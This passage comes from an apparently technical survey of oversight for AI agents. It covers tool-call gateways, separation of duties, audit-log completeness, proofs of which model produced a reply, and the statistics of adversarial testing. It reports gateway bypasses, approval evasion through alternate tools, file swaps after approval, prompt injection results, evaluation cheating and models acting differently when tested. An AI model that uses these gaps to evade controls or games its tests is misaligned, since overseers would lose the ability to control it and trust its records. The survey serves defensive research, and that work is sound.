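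In another comparison, using nine cases drawn from a study of agent failures, the full design blocked all nine attacks, while a version that checked only arguments, not identity, blocked four. In the other five, an impostor used a tool that the real owner was allowed to use.

In a banking test, the gateway stopped seven payments and account changes that served an attacker. But it also refused a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. Neither model had let an attack succeed without the gateway, so in this test the gateway reduced usefulness without making attacks less successful. A "confirm" level like Mandato's would have referred the payment to a person instead.

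### How long the checks take

Nian and colleagues report the delay added by Aegis, a firewall that checks agents' tool calls before they run. Across 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds. It was at most 14.7 milliseconds for 95% of calls and 23.1 milliseconds for 99%. These times include the network request to the firewall and the evaluation of its policies. An agent that made 50 calls would wait about 0.4 seconds longer, which is less than a single model call usually takes.

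Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Its signed entries record the tool, arguments, output and decision. They identify the component that made the call, but not the full chain of people and agents behind it.

Reported times for other gateways are much shorter, partly because they cover less of the work. Kodathala gives at most 0.03 milliseconds for a decision, and the checks in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents from different organisations, took about 0.17 milliseconds per request on a laptop. *Governed MCP* (2026), which builds the gateway into an operating system's kernel, takes about 0.01 milliseconds to apply its fixed rules but estimates that saving each decision durably would add a millisecond. Kodathala's figure supposedly includes two database writes, so it probably leaves out the wait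 until they are safely on disk.

Waiting for the record to be saved before running an action makes the record reliable after a crash. *Governed MCP* leaves this wait out of its current design because it would reduce the number of calls the system can handle. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026), another gateway design, writes its audit log in the background. With either design, a crash could lose the entry for an action that has already run. For an agent that pays invoices, avoiding this loss seems worth an extra millisecond.

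### What separation of duties achieved

Separation of duties is the accounting principle that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive transaction. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies this principle to an agent that runs commands on a Windows computer. One component drafts an action, a policy gate decides whether to allow it, an executor checks the approval again before acting, and an auditor reviews the log.

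The main test used 54 harmless tasks and 117 disguised dangerous commands, such as one to delete a protected file with its path written in an unusual way.

| Configuration | Dangerous commands allowed | Harmless tasks denied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No checks | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules applied to the command's text | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

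The sandbox, which limits the files a program can change, accounts for the last drop in dangerous commands and all of the denied harmless tasks. The gate allowed work in some folders that the sandbox had closed, so an operator could avoid some denials by setting both to allow the same folders.

The 7.7% comes from a model of how the sandbox should behave. When Jing ran commands in the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that could be evaluated took effect (7.6%). The model had not predicted that any of these five would succeed, so the close match is a coincidence. Three of the five only deleted files inside the agent's workspace.

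Jing also prompted three models to seek approval before any dangerous action, then gave them 59 of the disguised commands. By Jing's count, between 89.8% and 100% got through, depending on the model. But Jing treats a request for approval as if the agent had then approved it itself, so a model that asked first, as the prompt required, counts as having failed. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 100%, asked for confirmation in about a third of all its calls. The comparison is fair for an agent that runs unattended, but it understates what the prompt would achieve if a careful person were there to answer.

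The ledger was complete when only one process wrote to it. With two processes writing at the same time, 9.66% of the records disappeared, and with eight, 31.32%. A lock that made the processes take turns, together with a forced write to disk, ended the losses but made each write take about 4.5 times as long. The records were lost even though every action had passed through the gate and nobody had tampered with the ledger, so checking every action does not guarantee a complete log.

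The gate also searches the ledger to check approvals, which took longer as the ledger grew. At 50,000 lines, finding a new approval took 164 milliseconds. Reading the file backwards reduced this to 0.83 milliseconds, but finding the oldest approval still took 228 milliseconds. Jing estimates that a few hundred decisions a day would produce 50,000 lines within a month or two. Delays measured on an empty log are therefore a poor estimate of the delays in a gateway that has been running for a year.

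### Why a click is weaker evidence than a grant

Many agents display "Approve this payment?" in their own chat window. If M. Lind clicks "yes", the harness itself records the click, as in the email case. The entry may not include the account she saw, and the bank has no reason to check the entry.

Lind has to sign in to the authorization server to approve a grant, and the gateway can refuse a payment that differs from the grant in any detail. If the agent showed Lind €4,200 and then requested a payment of €4,900, the log would still contain Lind's click, but the payment wouldn't match the grant.

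Jing's experiments show why the details of an action have to match the recorded permission. An early version of the gate verified the description of an action but not the file that would run. In two of seven tests, an attacker swapped the file after approval and deleted a decoy. Once the gate checked the file's exact contents, none of the seven attacks ran. Another version let an agent use the same approval twice, until Jing made each approval valid only once.

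AIMS, the IETF draft on agent permissions, states that a confirmation in the agent's interface does not by itself count as authorization (an earlier version of the draft is Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, 2026). According to API Evangelist, a site about software interfaces, the agent must turn the confirmation into a real authorization event before it uses the protected resource. AIMS lets each firm decide how precise a grant must be. A grant worded only as "may make payments" would come from the right server but wouldn't show that anyone had approved a particular payment.

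Zhao and colleagues point out that even an exact grant can't show what Lind understood. The approval screen should at least take the account and amount from the request instead of from the agent's summary. Mandato's screen shows the actual call next to the clause that requires confirmation.

### Approving every step or a whole batch

Suppose an agent proposes 300 actions a day and a person spends 20 seconds reviewing each, or 100 minutes in total. If one action in a thousand is wrong, the person sees a bad one about every three days, and would probably stop reading each request carefully. The log would still contain 300 valid grants a day and look like a record of close supervision.

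None of these studies measures how attentive approvers are. Racioppi plans to record how long people take to confirm and how often they abandon a request. Very short times would suggest that approvers were not reading the requests, though a long time could just mean that someone was away from their desk.

Batching permissions reduces the number of decisions. In the email policy that Zhao and colleagues constructed, one grant may list several documents for the same recipient. The firm has at least three options for twenty payments.

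| What the person approves | Decisions | What the agent can still choose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each payment as it comes up | 20 | Nothing about that payment |
| A list of 20 exact payments | 1 | The order and timing |
| Up to €5,000 to any listed supplier, €20,000 in total, this week | 1 | The suppliers, amounts and timing, within the limits |

The exact list gives an auditor the same evidence about each payment as twenty separate grants. It may also help the approver, who can see two invoices for the same delivery side by side. She may still skim the list, so it should be short. Approving limits makes sense for work that nobody can list in advance, but the record then shows only that she accepted the limits, so a firm that relies on them shouldn't claim that "a person approves every payment".

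Approval rules can also miss actions that have the same effect as the ones they cover. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) calls this approval evasion. If only the transfer tool requires approval, for example, the agent could set up a standing order instead. Tallam would require approval for any action that uses a given power, such as moving money, whichever tool the agent chooses. Someone then has to work out which powers each tool has, including indirect ones. Changing a supplier's account number doesn't move money, but it determines where the next payment goes.

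### Letting an ordinary program decide

With a gateway, the model still selects which action to try next. Alternatively, an ordinary program can keep control. It reads the invoice number, finds the order and compares the amounts, then sends the model one question, such as whether the goods described on the invoice match the order. The program accepts only "yes", "no" or "unsure" as an answer.

The programmer decides in advance what each of the model's answers can do. "Yes" might release a payment below €1,000 and send a larger one to a person, while "no" stops it. The model can't choose the account or add a step. With a log of these questions and answers, an auditor doesn't have to work out which of the model's statements led to the payment. A misleading invoice can still produce a wrong "yes", but the damage is limited to the actions the programmer assigned to that answer.

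The process can handle only situations that somebody anticipated. If a supplier delivers half an order and sends a credit note for the rest, the program may have no branch for that case, and would then have to stop. The model could propose new steps for the program to check, perhaps with a person's approval. But even if the program confirms that the steps can run, they may not be sensible, and each new step brings back some of the uncertainty the fixed process was meant to remove.

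CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, gives a rough idea of how much such restrictions reduce task completion. It derives the sequence of steps from the user's request, so text that the agent reads later can't change it. Tallam reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% without this protection. A fully fixed process would probably do worse on varied tasks like these, but it might handle routine invoices just as well as an unrestricted agent.

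### Can a gateway make records complete by construction?

Tallam's architecture extends the gateway to everything an agent does. A central component, the reasoning plane, makes a single decision based on the agent's plan, its earlier actions and the people or agents that gave it authority. Four other planes carry out the decision. For the payment, the network plane opens a connection to the bank, the identity plane issues a short-lived credential, the endpoint plane checks the machine, and the data plane limits which records the agent can read. Each plane's report back becomes part of one record.

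An action doesn't go ahead if a plane that must respond first can't do its part. Tallam concludes that every action carried out through the architecture has a record showing who authorised it and how each plane applied the decision. The log would be complete because no action could happen without a decision, so nobody would have to remember to log actions. Tallam argues for this property but doesn't prove it formally. The core of the policy engine passed its own tests, but Tallam has not run the full system against a live-agent benchmark.

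The sequence of checks leaves a gap because the action takes effect at the fifth of the reasoning plane's seven intervention points, but the system doesn't seal the record until the seventh. If the recorder fails in between, a payment could go out without a sealed record. The architecture can try to reverse an action, but Tallam acknowledges that some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. The design already saves a checkpoint just before the action, and durably storing the decision at the same moment would close the gap.

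Bypasses of the permission check are harder to rule out. Kodathala connected two agent products to aiAuthZ but left their built-in tools switched on. The model used those tools for the sensitive action without going through the gateway, so the gateway had no record of it. Jing's sandbox had a similar gap. It blocked writing outside the workspace, but in one test a command deleted a file on another drive without any sign of a refusal.

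Kodathala suggests checking the agent's configuration for overlapping tools, closing every network route except the one to the gateway, and keeping all credentials on the gateway. The last measure works well for payments, because the bank will reject an agent that can't identify itself. The auditor can then compare the gateway's log with the bank statement, which the firm doesn't write. Keeping credentials on the gateway works less well for local files, which an agent may be able to change without a password.

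These measures ensure that the record covers every action the agent takes, but not every action the firm takes. The firm holds the bank credentials and runs the gateway, so an employee could make a payment without an entry and later blame the agent. Tallam also treats the reasoning plane itself as a trusted part of the system. A customer in dispute with the firm would therefore still need evidence from an outside party, such as the bank.

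A complete record also doesn't show whether an action follows rules about meaning. Suppose the invoice from Norvik Paper is for goods that never arrived. The account, amount, quota and grant are all in order, so the gateway correctly permits the payment. The firm can partly address this by adding a required field for the warehouse's delivery number, but no such field can establish that the price was fair or that the firm needed the paper.

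A gateway can use another model to judge such questions. This adds between 150 and 500 milliseconds in *Authenticated Workflows* and about 358 in *Governed MCP*, far more than the fixed rules take. The log then contains the second model's judgment, which may be wrong. When Kodathala ran the eight attack scenarios through a model that screens for harmful content, the model flagged only four, because the others read like ordinary requests.

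## Proving which model and code produced a decision

Suppose the log entry for the disputed email names the model that wrote it as "Model L, version 3", which the firm tested before letting the agent write to outsiders. The harness signed the entry, so an auditor can verify where the entry came from. But the harness can record only which model it requested. The provider may have sent the request to a cheaper model, or someone with access to its servers may have altered the reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes this problem and warns that a good reply is not reliable evidence of which model wrote it. Outside evaluators also can't confirm that the model they tested is the one the provider serves, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

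A logged hash does not prove which code ran, either. The Flight Recorder of Bindschaedler and colleagues logs a hash of the mail wrapper, but an intruder could run an altered wrapper and log the hash of the approved one.

### A published hash of the weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model responds. If $W$ stands for the weights and $H$ for a hash function, the provider can commit to them by publishing

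$$c_W = H(W).$$

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) describes this arrangement. The hash keeps the weights secret, which matters to providers because training is expensive. Providers often round a model's weights to save memory, and each rounded copy has a different hash, so it needs its own commitment.

A provider can still publish the hash of one model and run another. To connect a reply to $c_W$, an auditor can rely on hardware that reports what it is running, repeat the calculation, or check a mathematical proof.

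### Remote attestation

Remote attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which code it is running. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that isolates a program's memory from the rest of the machine and from the machine's owner. A provider could use it for the email agent's model as follows.

1. The provider publishes the source code of its server program, with instructions that let anyone compile it into exactly the same file. The hash of that file is the program's measurement, $m$.
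2. When the server starts, the processor hashes the code that it loads.
3. The program loads the weights, hashes them, and stops unless the result equals $c_W$, which is part of the published code.
4. The program creates a signing key in its protected memory. The processor signs a report with the measurement, the public half of the key, and a random number from the auditor, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report.
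5. The auditor checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and compares the measurement with the published build. The auditor can then accept replies signed with the program's key.

Without the check on the weights, the report shows only that a genuine chip ran a known server program, which could have loaded any model.

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to cover those too. In confidential computing, a GPU protects its own memory, issues its own report and exchanges encrypted data with the main processor. 0G (2026), a company with a network of AI servers, combines Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 or H200 GPUs in this way. The signing key is created inside the protected environment, reports from both processors authenticate it, and the server signs every reply. The chips perform the model's ordinary calculation, so the overhead is small compared with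 that of a mathematical proof.

The reference values must also be public. In Google's Private AI Compute, a server gets its credentials only if its report matches "internal reference values", according to a Google document quoted in noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. This keeps unapproved servers out of Google's system, but an outside auditor without the values and the code behind them would have to take Google's word for what the values represent.

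Trusted hardware has known weaknesses to physical tampering and to side channels, such as timing, that leak secrets. noze reports that NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the H100's protection. 0G's claim that its design makes unauthorised access "physically impossible" is therefore too strong. The provider or its data centre has the easiest physical access to the server, and may be the party the customer distrusts.

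A measurement also doesn't show that the code is free of bugs. If an attacker exploits a flaw in the running program to change its replies, the measurement stays the same and the program signs the altered text.

One large advantage of attestation for agents is that it works for ordinary code as well as models. If the firm ran its harness and mail wrapper in trusted hardware, the auditor could establish which version of the wrapper attached customers.csv.

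### Running the input again

An auditor who has the weights can instead rerun the model. The log must contain the model's settings, any random seed (the number that determines its random choices) and the exact input, including everything the agent had read. The auditor confirms that the weights match $c_W$, runs the input and compares the new reply with the recorded one.

Even an honest provider can fail a test that requires identical text. GPUs store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can affect the result. With four significant digits, for example,

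$$(1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 1000, \qquad 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 1001.$$

A GPU divides long sums among many parallel units. How it divides them can depend on the type of GPU, the software and the number of other requests it is processing. The resulting differences in the sums are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks next if two candidates are almost tied. The rest of the reply may then differ as well. If each token had a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing this way, a 1,000-token reply would be identical only about 37% of the time.

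Anthropic's researchers found a similar mismatch when they tested FlashProve, a prototype that produces zero-knowledge proofs for a version of a model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. According to Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, they compared 192 replies from ordinary inference (running a trained model) with the whole-number version's top choices. No reply matched at every position, so an auditor who required an exact match would have wrongly suspected the provider all 192 times.

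Deterministic inference removes these differences. The provider fixes the random seed and uses GPU routines that always add numbers in the same order, whatever else the GPU is doing. This usually makes inference somewhat slower, and the auditor may need the same type of GPU and the same software. Whole-number arithmetic also works, because the order of addition doesn't matter when nothing is rounded. The provider then has to serve the whole-number version to its customers.

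In *GaleStorm™*, Young, Teske and Thornton avoid part of the problem by making only the rules repeatable. In their design for checking medical bills and financial transactions, a simple virtual machine applies the rules with fixed-precision arithmetic, so any checker should get the same verdict. The AI models that assess each case run in trusted hardware. Young and colleagues have not yet done the main evaluation, which includes testing whether results are identical across different kinds of trusted hardware.

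Reruns also work as spot checks. If a provider used a cheaper model for 5% of replies, exact reruns of 100 random replies would have a 99% chance of including at least one substitution. To check a single disputed email, the auditor has to rerun that reply.

### Fingerprints that tolerate small differences

Comparing a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output, tolerates small differences better than comparing text does. In TOPLOC, which takes this approach, the provider sends a compact fingerprint encoding the largest activations and their positions. The auditor recomputes the activations and checks that the largest ones are in the same positions and have nearly the same values.

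For example, the fingerprint might list 8.31 at position 12 and 7.95 at position 407. If the auditor gets 8.30 and 7.96 at those positions, rounding could plausibly explain the differences. An unrelated model would probably have its largest activations at other positions. The check is also faster than generating the reply, because the auditor already has the full text and can process its tokens in parallel.

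The auditor must decide how much difference to allow. A strict limit may flag an honest provider that uses a different type of GPU, while a loose one may accept a rounded copy of the model. A copy retrained slightly to behave badly in rare situations could be especially hard to detect, because its activations would be almost normal on most inputs.

A provider could also have a small model write the reply, then run the finished text through the committed model to obtain genuine activations. This could still save money, since processing existing text takes less computing time than generating it. So the auditor should also check that the committed model would likely have chosen the tokens in the reply.

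### Proving the calculation without revealing the weights

Rerunning a model is impossible if the provider won't share the weights with anyone. A zero-knowledge proof lets the provider show that

$$\text{some } W \text{ satisfies } H(W) = c_W \text{ and } y = f_W(x),$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ the reply and $f_W$ the model's calculation. The auditor sees $x$, $y$, $c_W$ and the proof, but not $W$. The proof must be sound, meaning that a provider has only a negligible chance of producing a valid proof of a false statement. It must also reveal nothing about the weights beyond what the reply itself reveals. The model's architecture is normally public, as Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues (2026), in *zkComposer*, assume.

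Most of a model's calculation consists of matrix multiplications, and Wang uses a random number to check each one with a single equation. Suppose a tiny layer has the inputs 2 and 3 and computes

$$(2,\ 3)\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = (8,\ 11).$$

The checker picks a random number $z$, multiplies the second column by it and adds the columns together. Correct outputs satisfy

$$8 + 11z = 2(1 + 4z) + 3(2 + z).$$

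If $z = 5$, both sides equal 63. If the provider had claimed the outputs 8 and 12, the left side would be 68 and the check would fail. But the false outputs 3 and 12 would pass, because $3 + 12 \times 5$ is also 63. The provider must therefore commit to its outputs before it learns $z$. In this example, a false pair can pass for at most one value of $z$, and real systems choose $z$ from an enormous range. They usually derive it from a hash of the commitments, so the provider can't choose it freely and the auditor doesn't have to take part.

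The full proof applies such checks to every layer without revealing the weights, and links each layer's output to the next layer's input. It handles operations other than multiplication partly with precomputed tables. Sanjaya and colleagues split the proof by groups of layers and by parts of the input, so a computer can work on the pieces in parallel. This made proofs for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, up to 6.84 times faster.

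These systems mostly work with whole numbers, so developers have to convert the model first. When Wang converted DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, it grew from 680 gigabytes to 2.5 terabytes.

### The largest models with proofs

Generating proofs has become much faster since 2025. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) took 44 minutes to prove a single token from LLaMA-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. *DiFR* (2025) reports that another system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, and cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply would take 18 days. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proved whole replies from Google's Gemma 3 at 86 tokens a minute, and checking the proofs took between 1 and 3.7 seconds.

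FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, produced proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, which appears to be the largest model proved so far. Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) gives Anthropic's figure for an earlier system, VerInf, on the same model.

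| System | Model | Reported proving speed | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ZKTorch | LLaMA-2-7B | 2,645.5 seconds for one token | Chen and colleagues |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 147.7 seconds for 64 tokens | Sanjaya and colleagues |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 86 tokens a minute | Gailly and colleagues |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens | Infobae |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 53 to 77 tokens a second | noze |
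| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | About 110 tokens a second | Help Net Security |

The hardware and the models differ, so most of these speeds aren't directly comparable. VerInf and FlashProve at least proved the same model. At its reported speed, FlashProve would need about nine seconds for the 1,000 tokens that took VerInf 14.3 hours. The figures for Attestable, a start-up, come from its own early tests, and it hasn't published its code or named its proof system, so outsiders can't check its claims.

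DeepSeek-V3 is larger than Maverick, but Wang proved only separate components of it. Proving one matrix multiplication took 204,138 seconds, more than two days, on a desktop workstation. Wang expects a GPU version to be several orders of magnitude faster.

### What a FlashProve proof costs and covers

Anthropic estimates that a proof takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as processing the same text with vLLM, a common program for running models. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. The commitment takes 39 minutes to prepare and covers about 16 million requests.

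The provider can produce the proof after it has answered, so it might prove only the replies that somebody disputes. If customers disputed one reply in 100,000, the proofs would add about 0.1% to its GPU time. The provider would have to store the inputs and use the whole-number version from the start. The customer or auditor should choose which replies to prove, because a provider that had switched models would choose replies from the model it claimed to use.

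FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens is a serious obstacle for agents. The email agent's instructions, customer records and web page could easily exceed it together. FlashProve also requires a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and assumes that the model doesn't choose words at random. Ticong reports that the main benchmark checked only one generated token per request, though checking every token in the reply made no measurable difference to speed. A more flexible setting accepts tokens that weren't the model's first choice. This suits ordinary inference better but gives less assurance that the committed model wrote the reply.

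The software that checks the proofs could also contain errors. The team used Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to establish that the protocol is sound and that a slow verifier accepts only what the theorem covers. The fast verifier has no such guarantee, although the two agreed on every test proof, so the auditor should probably use the slow one in an important dispute. Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match exactly. It also warns that proof generation time might leak information about the weights.

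*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster protocol. The provider commits to all the activations in a run, then reveals those on a path through the network and the weights needed to check them. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.44, whereas zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to prove a run of the same 7-billion-parameter model. The protocol is faster because it checks only part of the calculation, so it could miss an error elsewhere. The auditor also sees some of the weights, which a zero-knowledge proof would keep hidden.

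### Attestable audits

An evaluator can use trusted hardware to bind a test result to one model and one test set. The 2025 paper *Attestable Audits* proposes this approach so that auditors and users can check a model without exposing sensitive data or proprietary weights.

The provider and the evaluator first agree on a test program $P$. Once its attestation report checks out, the provider sends it the encrypted weights $W$ and the evaluator sends the encrypted test set $T$. Neither side sees the other's material. The program runs the test, computes a score $s$ and signs

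$$A = \mathrm{Sign}\big(H(P),\ H(W),\ H(T),\ s\big)$$

with a key that exists only inside the protected environment. A customer can later compare the hash of the weights in this certificate with the one in the attestation for a reply. If they match, the provider served the weights that took the test. The weaknesses of trusted hardware still apply, and *Attestable Audits* (2025) acknowledges the dependence on hardware providers.

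A true certificate can still mislead if a provider tests twenty versions of a model and publishes only the best result. The evaluator can prevent this by keeping a list of every run. The email agent's prompt and tools also affect what it does, so testing the model alone may provide little information about the agent. The test program should include the harness where possible. The quality of the test questions is a separate matter of test design.

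Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the trusted hardware in short tests. At FlashProve's reported speed, a test with 1,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about 2.6 hours to prove on one GPU and nearly five hours to check, one proof at a time. That seems practical for an audit done once per model. Infobae reports that Anthropic has this use in mind, among others, so that evaluators could confirm they had tested the model the public gets.

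### A genuine reply can still be wrong

The methods differ in whom the auditor has to trust and in how closely they tie a reply to the weights.

| Method | Whom or what one must trust | Cost | What it shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote attestation | The chip maker, the machine's physical security and the published code | Close to an ordinary run | The stated code signed this reply, with the committed weights if the code checks them |
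| Exact re-execution | An auditor who has the weights | About one more run, plus slower deterministic inference | The committed weights give this reply to this input |
| Activation fingerprints | An auditor who has the weights, and the chosen limit on differences | One fast pass over the finished text | The committed weights, or very similar ones, processed this text |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and the verifier software | 70 to 95 times the GPU time with FlashProve | The committed weights give this reply to this input |
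| Attestable audit | The same as for remote attestation | One run of the test | These weights got this score on this test set |

All of these methods show that a computation took place, not that its output was right. If a model classifies the goods on Norvik Paper's invoice as matching the order, a valid proof shows only that the committed model produced that result.

Proofs also can't show that the model's stated reasons are true. But a proof does tie the reply to a specific input and set of weights, which helps an auditor who reruns the email agent's model without the web page. If the auditor can use the committed weights, any change in the reply can't be due to a different model.

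Young and colleagues argue that attestation also addresses AI systems that behave well in evaluations but differently in deployment, because the hardware attests every run. Attestation can show that the same weights ran in both settings. However, a model can respond differently to an input that looks like a test, and each response would still have a valid attestation.

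## Adversarial tests and what a passed test shows

An attestable audit can tie a test score to one set of weights, but the value of the score depends on how the testers worked. Suppose the firm wants to assure customers that its email agent won't leak their data when a document it reads contains hidden instructions, so it hires a team to write such documents. After 3,000 attempts, the team hasn't obtained any customer records. This result supports a much narrower claim than that the agent is safe, and only if the firm and the testers agreed on several things before they began.

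### What to fix before testing

A test protocol is the written plan for a test. The table shows what one might contain for the email agent.

| Part | Example | What can go wrong without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | The agent emails no customer record to an unlisted address when a document contains hidden instructions | After a leak, the firm says the claim never covered that kind of document |
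| System version | Hashes of the model, prompt, tools, harness and guardrails | The firm tests with a strict guardrail and deploys a looser one |
| Attackers' access and budget | Two people with an automated attacker, five days, 3,000 attempts, and sight of the prompt | An afternoon's work and a month's work both become "experts failed" |
| Scoring rule | Any planted customer record that reaches the outside mail server is a failure | Someone decides that a leaked name without an address doesn't count |
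| Stopping rule | Stop after 3,000 attempts, whatever the results | The testers stop while the results look good |
| Publication | Report every failure and every abandoned run | The firm publishes only its last clean round |

Anyone who makes these choices after seeing the results can turn a failure into a pass, even unintentionally. In *CatchBench*, a benchmark for methods that look for faults in agents, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several methods with a fixed score of 0.70 on two sets of agent runs. They chose the comparisons for one set before scoring it, but assembled those for the other after looking at the scores, so they call the second group of comparisons exploratory.

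The version tested matters because a small change can affect the result. Apollo Research, an outside tester, examined a "near-final, representative version" of GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The released model may well behave the same way, but outsiders have to take OpenAI's word that the tested version was representative. An operator who then adds a prompt and tools has a system that Apollo did not test.

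Whether a system passes an adversarial test can depend entirely on how long the testers keep trying. The UK AI Security Institute found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The time its testers needed to find a general method rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. If they had stopped after an hour, they would have reported the older model as vulnerable and the newer one as secure.

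OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT Agent in which persistence made a similar difference. Testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws that they initially thought an attacker couldn't use. After more analysis, they combined the flaws with another weakness in an attack that worked about half the time. A report written after the initial assessment would have been much more reassuring.

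Scoring rules need care because models can reach the right result in the wrong way. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A program that checks only the final answer would count successful cheating as skill. In a test of whether a model obeys its limits, it could miss a violation. Someone therefore has to read at least some of the transcripts, and the protocol should specify which ones.

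### What 3,000 clean trials show

Let $p$ be the chance that the agent fails on one attempt. If the attempts are independent and $p$ stays the same throughout, the chance of $n$ passes and no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ for which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

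The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For the email agent,

$$1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.000998,$$

or about 0.1%. An agent that failed this often would leak data about 1,000 times in a million uses of the kind tested, and would still have a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 3,000 trials.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows in a million uses |
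| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2.95% | About 29,500 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | About 1,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | About 150 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | About 1 |

The 95% confidence level describes the method, which gives a bound below the true rate at most one time in twenty. To say that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.1%, the testers would need an estimate of how likely different rates were before the test.

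That guarantee covers one test. If the firm repeated the test 14 times with an agent that fails 0.1% of the time, it would have about an even chance of getting at least one test with no failures. A customer who saw only that test would be misled. Restarting the count after each failure is worse, since any agent that usually works will eventually pass 3,000 times in a row. If the firm repairs the agent after a failure, it can fairly start a new count for the new version, but it should publish the old count too.

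A stopping rule can depend on the results if the testers account for this in their statistics. AISI has released a tool that continues an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops it where estimates are precise or stable enough. This saves computing time, but stopping early can miss rare failures. An agent that fails once in a thousand attempts on average has a 61% chance of passing the first 500, and those passes can look stable enough to end the test.

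Independence is often the weakest assumption. If the testers wrote only 30 documents and ran each 100 times, and the agent handles a given document the same way every time, the test contains 30 independent trials instead of 3,000. The upper bound for new documents is then about 9.5%, almost a hundred times higher than with 3,000 independent trials.

### Attackers who learn

The formula also holds only if each attempt has the same chance of success. An attacker who reads the agent's replies can improve with each attempt, so the thousandth may be far more likely to succeed than the first. An attacker can also save a document that worked and send it to every firm that uses the same agent.

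OpenAI tested Astra with fixed and adaptive attacks. The fixed attacks were prompts that attacking programs had written to get past earlier models, so comparisons with those models are somewhat unfair, and OpenAI says it expected their lower scores. Half of these prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data, so they at least test whether the improvement extends to unfamiliar attacks.

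The adaptive attackers could respond to Astra's answers over several turns. For a budget of $n$ attempts, OpenAI counted Astra as passing only if all $n$ failed. This is closer to what an operator needs to know than the average success rate, because one leak may be enough to cause harm.

An agent can resist a high share of attacks on average and still be exposed. With Astra, the model resisted 99.79% of attacks that hid instructions in material an agent reads, up from 96.23%. The table shows what these averages would imply if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

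| Attempts | Chance of at least one success at 96.23% | Chance of at least one success at 99.79% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 32% | 2% |
| 100 | 98% | 19% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 88% |

The improvement is large for an attacker who tries ten times and much smaller for one who can try a thousand times. Real attackers could do better than the table suggests if they learn from failures, or worse if all their attempts are variations on an idea that never works against this model.

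### Certified guarantees cover only small changes

A certified guarantee is a proof that no change to an input within a stated limit can alter the system's output, so it holds however clever the attacker is. Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), provides such a guarantee for classifiers, programs that assign a label to an input.

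Suppose a classifier sorts scanned pages into invoices, contracts and letters. The smoothed version adds random noise to many copies of a page, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. The noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability of the most common label and $p_B$ an upper bound on the probability of any other. The label then stays the same for every change $\delta$ to the page that satisfies

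$$\|\delta\|_2 < R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\|\delta\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

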